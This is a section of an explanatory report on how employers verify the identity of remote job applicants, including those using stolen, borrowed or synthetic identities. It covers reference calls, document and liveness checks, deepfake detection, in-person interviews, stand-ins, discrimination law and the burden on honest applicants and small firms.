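Sites should usually ask a flagged user for proof of identity before banning them. Most honest users would lose a few minutes and some privacy, so a site can accept many more false alarms than with bans. In 2024 Upwork approved 10,790 appeals against temporary suspensions, about 96% of them because the user had completed the required steps. Some honest users will still struggle, for example because they lack the right document. The check also does little against rented accounts, because the real owner can come back and pass it.

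## Identity checks by employers

An employer can phone an applicant's past employers, meet the applicant and control the computer they will use, but each of these checks proves something fairly narrow. Unlike a platform, an employer can't see how many accounts an applicant runs or where they log in from.

The table rates the main checks against the three types of false identity. The ratings are based mostly on how the checks work and on individual cases, because researchers have measured error rates only for the automated checks.

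| Check | What it can establish | Stolen identity | Borrowed identity | Synthetic identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling past employers and schools | Someone with this name has this history | Weak, unless the referee sees the applicant's face | Weak, because the history is real | Strong, unless an accomplice answers |
| Background check | The name has a clean record | Weak | Weak | Moderate, because an invented person has few records |
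| Document and face match with a liveness check | A live person matches the document | Good only if it catches forged documents | Weak, because the owner can take it | Good only if it catches forged documents |
| Deepfake detection on calls | The face on screen is real | Helps only if the worker uses a deepfake | Helps only if the worker uses a deepfake | Helps only if the worker uses a deepfake |
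| Unscripted questions | The person knows the places and work they claim to know | Moderate | Moderate, unless the owner answers | Moderate |
| Meeting in person | The applicant exists and has this face | Strong, unless a stand-in attends | Weak, because the owner can attend | Strong, unless a stand-in attends |
| Handing over the laptop against photo ID | The person on the document received it | Strong, unless a stand-in has a forged document | Weak, because the owner can collect it | Strong, unless a stand-in has a forged document |
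| Repeated checks at work | The person hired is doing the work | Strong if unannounced | Moderate, and better than the other checks | Strong if unannounced |

### Past employers and background checks

Fake references are the fraud recruiters report most often. In a 2026 Greenhouse survey, 51% of recruiters had noticed them in the past year, compared with 35% for exaggerated CVs, according to FM magazine's *AI hiring saves time, but fraud risks are growing*.

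In July 2025, the FBI advised employers to confirm jobs and degrees directly with the company or school. Conant and Tilley add that referees should write from a work email address and the employer should then call the organisation's main switchboard. This stops an accomplice who has only a mobile phone and a free email account, but not the registered sham companies that Amazon found, where a real person confirms the job.

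*‘Anthony from Staten Island’ said he developed a chat tool for Meta* (Gerut, 2025) describes an applicant who told Socure, a company that sells identity verification, that he had created one of Meta's main chat applications. Socure asked some of its staff who had worked at Meta at the time, and none of them knew him. This would prove little about an ordinary engineer at a company as large as Meta, but colleagues would probably remember someone who built an important product. If Anthony had used a real Meta engineer's name, the staff might have vouched for that engineer, as a referee did for The Markup's impostor before seeing a screenshot of him.

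Background checks have the same weakness, as KnowBe4 discovered. Checking how long an applicant's contact details have been linked to their name can reveal more. Anthony's email address and phone number had been linked to his for only a few weeks. But honest people change their numbers too, and someone who hijacks an old account also gets its history.

### Document checks and liveness tests

Remote identity verification usually has three steps. Software examines a picture of the applicant's identity document, compares its portrait with a selfie, and runs a liveness check to determine whether the selfie shows a person who is present. The US Department of Homeland Security tested commercial products for all three steps in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally.

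Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that one document checker accepted 13.8% of forgeries, although it rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of forgeries. Only one of the seven checkers met the Department of Homeland Security's minimum standards for both kinds of error.

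Liveness checks are either passive, examining an ordinary selfie, or active, requiring the user to do something such as blink or move. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* gives results for 18 systems, and the table combines them with the results for documents.

| Type of check | Systems tested | Stopped enough fakes | Accepted enough genuine users or documents |
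|---|---|---|---|
| Document | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Passive liveness | 12 | 1 | 8 |
| Active liveness | 6 | 3 | 2 |

The best passive liveness check accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. One active check stopped every attack but rejected about 6% of genuine users. Results also varied widely in the Department of Homeland Security's previous round of tests. The median error rate on attacks with screens and printouts was 2%, but one system's was 88%, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. An employer who buys a liveness check without seeing independent results could therefore get a very good one or a nearly useless one.

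Matching faces to documents works better, and 10 of 16 systems met the minimum standard. The matching is less reliable when the impostor is demographically similar to the document's real owner. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that the median system wrongly matched such pairs about 11 times as often as random pairs. At that ratio, a system that wrongly matched one random pair in 10,000 would wrongly match about one similar pair in 900, which is still a low rate.

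A North Korean worker who puts their own photograph on a stolen document doesn't need a lookalike or a deepfake. The second and third steps correctly pass the worker, so only the document check can expose the fraud, and most of the tested products failed at that step. A passport with a chip offers better protection if the provider reads the chip. The chip holds a digitally signed copy of the photograph, which an edited picture wouldn't match, though none of these checks helps against a borrowed identity.

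*Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), published by the US government's standards agency, NIST, is the current US standard for proving identity online. It sets error limits for each step. Face matching may accept the wrong person at most once in 10,000 comparisons and reject the right person at most once in 100. Liveness checks must accept fewer than 7% of attacks. Document checks may accept up to 10% of forgeries and reject up to 10% of genuine documents. The standard is written mainly for federal online services. Private employers don't have to follow it, but they can ask a provider whether it complies.

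### What vendors claim about liveness checks

Homeland Security does not name the companies it tests, so the public learns who did well mostly from companies that announce their own good results. Paravision supplied the best passive system and says its results show that secure passive liveness detection is possible on a large scale. The results support this for Paravision's own product. A Paravision executive also told Biometric Update that passive checks are no longer weaker than active ones. This goes too far, since one of the 12 passive systems stopped enough attacks, compared with three of the six active ones. Another company, Aware, announced that its active system had let no attacks through, but the announcement covered only two classes of attack.

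Products may also do worse in ordinary homes than their makers expect. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, tested nine commercial passive systems on selfies of 634 volunteers. The vendors had set them to reject about 1% of genuine people. On average, the systems rejected 4% in office lighting with a staff member's help, 8% when volunteers took their own selfies with an app, and 14% in low light. A few bad systems raised these averages, and one rejected 66% of people in low light on one model of phone. Only one system stayed below 3% on every phone and in every setting. An honest applicant could therefore fail the check by taking a selfie in a dim room.

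### Deepfake detectors and gestures on video calls

The Homeland Security tests covered attempts to fool a camera by showing it something fake, such as a mask or a picture on a screen. In a video interview, the faker's software usually feeds altered video straight into the call. NIST treats this as a separate problem and requires identity services to look for signs of such software. When a staff member is on the call, the service must also ask the user to make random movements.

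*Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) tested whether asking people to make random movements helps detect two real-time face-swapping programs. Six volunteers recorded 36 genuine sessions and 72 with a swapped face. In each session they sat still for two seconds, then made requested movements, such as turning their head, smiling or covering part of their face. The complete system accepted two of the 72 attacks (2.8%) and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions (11.1%).

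Firc and colleagues tested how much the movements helped by comparing a deepfake detector's scores for each part of a session. They measured AUC, the chance that the detector rates a random fake session as more suspicious than a random genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The AUC was 0.878 while people sat still and 0.988 over all their movements. The improvement is large, but six people and two programs are too few to predict the result for other software.

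Some movements may make deepfakes harder to detect. The FBI advises interviewers to ask applicants to wave a hand in front of their face, because this can disrupt a deepfake. Firc and colleagues found that covering the face lowered a detector's AUC from 0.910 to 0.840 against one deepfake program and made no clear difference against another. The drop fits Jake Moore's experience with newer face-swapping software. Scores against both programs were higher when the person turned their head than when they sat still, but the differences were small enough to be chance. A human interviewer might notice different faults than a detector does. Still, interviewers should ask for several movements and not rely on the hand-wave alone.

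The fake sessions also took longer, typically by about a second per movement. A slow connection would have the same effect, as would an applicant who has trouble hearing the instruction or moving.

Detecting a deepfake from the video alone is harder. *Media Intelligence Platform* (2026) compares 19 detectors that do this on 1,000 recorded videos, half of them fake, from ten collections. One had an AUC of 0.845, so given one genuine video and one fake, it would rank the genuine one as more suspicious about 15% of the time. Live calls add problems such as compression and poor lighting. Because deepfakes are rare in most applicant pools, an employer who relied on such a detector alone would mostly flag honest people.

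### Unscripted questions

Interviewers can expose a false history by asking questions, without special equipment. Anthony spoke fluently for the first 20 minutes of his interview with Socure, then lost his place when the interviewer asked two-part questions that needed further explanation. Conant and Tilley recommend that applicants write code while a recruiter watches. Both methods make it harder to read out answers from a chatbot or an accomplice, but some honest applicants also get nervous and lose their place.

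Answers to questions about places are easier to judge. The FBI suggests asking the applicant to turn off any virtual background, point the camera out of a window and describe what is there. An applicant in China who claims to live in Texas would struggle to do this. The test is weaker when a facilitator attends the interview from the claimed address, and it can embarrass an honest applicant who shares a room or is away from home.

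Some technology founders ask candidates to insult Kim Jong Un, the North Korean leader, before a formal interview. Human Resources Director's *North Korean scammers are getting hired, then holding companies to ransom* (2026) mentions a version in which candidates must call him a pig. Gerut explains that founders do this because North Korean workers are under constant surveillance and face severe punishment for insulting Kim.

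Asking an applicant to criticize Kim Jong Un takes little time, and a real North Korean worker may well refuse. But nobody has published how often such workers refuse or how often honest applicants do. An honest person might find the request unprofessional, suspect a scam or worry about relatives in the region. Since honest applicants usually far outnumber North Koreans, even a small share of refusals among them could produce more false alarms than real detections. North Korean teams also pay freelancers to sit interviews, and those freelancers have no such reason to refuse. The question doesn't help detect impostors from other countries, and an employer who asks only people who look or sound Korean would be discriminating against them. Questions about the applicant's past work are a better use of interview time.

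### The return of in-person interviews

Google, Cisco and McKinsey have brought back face-to-face interviews, partly to stop impersonation and partly because candidates were using AI to solve coding tasks, according to SHRM's *Quick Hits August 25*. In a Greenhouse survey of 665 American recruiters and hiring managers, published in November 2025, 39% of managers said they were holding more in-person interviews to verify candidates, HR Dive reports. In another survey of managers, covered in TechRadar's *Employers admit candidates faking identities with AI are outsmarting them*, almost two-thirds said their organisation had updated its hiring procedures in the past year because of identity fraud and AI. When asked about defences, 36% favoured in-person verification, 31% fraud detection software and 24% stronger background checks.

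More recent figures cover interviews in general. In a Greenhouse survey, 90% of 500 British and Irish respondents had changed their hiring process because of fake or AI-generated applications, according to Kitson's *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications* (2026). Of those who had made changes, 49% had added another interview with a human, or about 44% of all 500 respondents. Across the five countries in the survey, the share was more than half, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *Is That Applicant Real?* (2026). Some of these extra interviews may be video calls, which are much weaker proof of identity than meeting in person.

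Greenhouse's chief executive, Daniel Chait, argues that adding human interviews can't solve the problem because only five in 100 applications reach one. He wants employers to offer every applicant an AI voice interview, a product Greenhouse promotes. These interviews might let more of the honest applicants make their case, but they are poor protection against false identities, since Jackie Morris, Moore's invented candidate, passed an interview with a company's AI avatar.

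Applicants may object to in-person interviews less than employers fear. Gartner found in 2025 that 62% of surveyed candidates said they would be more likely to apply for a job if it required one. Some might change their minds if they had to pay for travel.

### Stand-ins and checks at work

A paid stand-in can deceive an employer even in a face-to-face interview. For example, an American who lends his name to a North Korean worker can attend the interview with his own driving licence, give his fingerprints, collect the laptop and let the worker control it from abroad. The employer has identified the American correctly but doesn't know who will do the work.

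The FBI recommends keeping images from interviews and comparing them with the person at later meetings. This catches a worker who hires someone for the interview and then appears on calls himself, but not an American who attends every call while someone else does the work. To detect that, the employer needs to test whether the person on screen did the work, for example by asking them without warning to explain a recent decision or finish a task while a colleague watches. Occasional days in the office can also test this. Amazon noticed that fraudulent workers' code got worse there.

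Identity checks make the fraud more expensive even when a stand-in can pass them. The cell that Nisos infiltrated offered to give a stand-in half of every salary. A worker who has to give up that much has less reason to use a stand-in for ordinary jobs.

Employers can also make fraud harder by controlling where they send the work laptop. The FBI tells them to send it only to the address on the worker's identity document, and to ask for more evidence if the worker wants it sent elsewhere. This blocks some laptop farms, but a forged document can carry the facilitator's address, so handing the laptop over in person is a stronger check.

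NEWS WIRE's *North Korean worker used fake ID to get remote IT job* (2026) reports a recent case in New Zealand in which a contractor at a large business used forged documents and a local address, and recruited a New Zealand citizen to receive and operate the laptop. The company became suspicious of the contractor's identity details and went to the authorities. It ended the contract and refused to pay, and the worker threatened to leak commercial information. The country's National Cyber Security Centre has since urged employers to interview remote staff face to face and have them collect equipment in person. Under those checks, the citizen in this case would have had to pose as the contractor in front of the employer, which is much riskier than accepting a delivered laptop.

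After the handover, employers can look for remote-access software, unexpected hardware and logins from the wrong place. The FBI also recommends comparing staff bank details, since several personas may share an account, and withholding access to company systems until the background check is complete. Conant and Tilley suggest giving new workers only the access they need at first, which limits the damage if other checks fail. Welling and colleagues warn that fraudulent workers often reapply under another name after being fired, with inside knowledge of what the company wants, so they suggest comparing new applicants' addresses, bank details and portfolios with those from past cases.

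Contractors are a gap in these checks because a staffing agency may be the only company that verifies their identity. Conant and Tilley advise clients to write identity checks into the contract and keep the right to audit them. They also recommend that employers test their own hiring process with simulated North Korean applicants. Few employers seem to have published the results of such tests, which would be better evidence than most of what exists.

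### Right-to-work checks and discrimination law

Right-to-work checks can miss a stolen identity, but because they are compulsory, employers may assume that they also establish who a worker is. In the United States, employers enrolled in E-Verify, a system that compares a worker's details with government records, can examine copies of the worker's documents and then see the originals on a live video call. A stolen identity can pass the comparison because its details are real. Welling and colleagues note that facilitators help workers pass both remote and in-person checks.

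British employers can have a certified service check the passports of British and Irish citizens remotely. Most foreign workers give the employer a code for a Home Office website, which displays their status and photograph. In either case the employer has to compare the photograph with the person starting work, which it can do by video. Forged documents are harder to use against the Home Office check because the photograph comes from the government. But someone using a borrowed identity can still pass, and a deepfake might fool the employer on a video call.

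In the United States, the Immigration and Nationality Act restricts employers' demands for additional documents and bans discrimination by citizenship status, while Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment decisions based on race or national origin. Welling and colleagues therefore advise employers to apply the same checks to everyone in similar roles and to record objective reasons for suspicion, which can include conflicting identity data or an unexplained login location, but not an accent or surname.

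Accents are also weak evidence of fraud. Anthony had an Italian-sounding surname and an accent that didn't fit his story about Staten Island. Rivka Little, Socure's chief growth officer, told Gerut that people "come in all kinds of packages" and that North Korean workers could easily choose names that match their accents. An employer who relied on such mismatches would reject honest immigrants and soon stop catching impostors.

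The same identity check can affect groups differently. Recent immigrants may have new phone numbers and few local records, and face-recognition software can make more mistakes with some groups. NIST requires that the error rate for any group defined by sex, age or skin tone be no more than 25% higher than the overall rate. For example, if 0.6% of all genuine users fail a face match, no more than 0.75% of genuine users in any group may fail. Employers can reduce the remaining harm by reviewing failed checks rather than rejecting people because of them.

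### Honest applicants and small firms

In Kitson's figures, 89% of employers believed they had turned away real candidates because their applications seemed fake or AI-generated. They can't be certain, since they didn't meet most of the people they rejected. But an employer that believes it is rejecting good candidates has a reason to make its checks more accurate, even if it doesn't care about fairness.

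Disabled people can have trouble with these checks. Some can't travel easily, which may be why they want remote work. Others can't follow instructions to turn their head or cover their face. Paravision reports that Homeland Security also found higher error rates among older users in some active systems. NIST's answer is trained staff, called trusted referees, who help people the normal process doesn't suit, including disabled people, homeless people and victims of identity theft. An employer could similarly send a member of staff to meet the applicant near home. The alternative has to be about as strict as the normal check, or impostors will ask for it too.

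Many honest people have good reason not to send identity documents to a company they have never visited. Only half of candidates in an early 2025 Gartner survey believed the jobs they were applying for were real. NIST's list of attacks includes criminals posing as employers to collect identity documents, and Gerut describes a woman who lost thousands of dollars after giving her ID and bank details to a fake recruiter. If every employer asks for a passport scan with the application, such scams become harder to recognise. Employers can avoid much of this problem by asking only finalists for documents and letting them confirm the request through the company's main phone number.

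Face scans raise a further problem because a person can replace a stolen password but not a face. NIST requires identity services to get explicit consent, publish how long they keep the data and explain how users can have it deleted. Consent offers weak protection, however, if refusing means losing the job, so a fair process also needs an alternative such as a meeting. Little's proposal is to check phone numbers and email addresses in the background without asking for ID. This is less work for applicants, but they may not know that anyone is checking them, and Socure sells such checks.

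Small firms have the least money for identity checks. Whether an in-person meeting is worth the expense depends on how likely fraud is and how much a fraudulent hire would cost. Suppose bringing a finalist to the office costs $1,000, a fraudulent hire costs $100,000, and a meeting would prevent half of such hires. The meeting then pays for itself if more than 2% of finalists would become fraudulent hires without it. That rate is conceivable for a remote programming job at a cryptocurrency company, but unlikely for most jobs. In the survey that TechRadar reports, nearly one in four managers guessed that fraudulent hires had cost their company more than $50,000 in the past year.

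A firm that can't afford meetings or software can still call a referee through a switchboard, send the referee a picture, keep a screenshot from the interview and limit what a new worker can access. These steps take perhaps an hour for each person it intends to hire.
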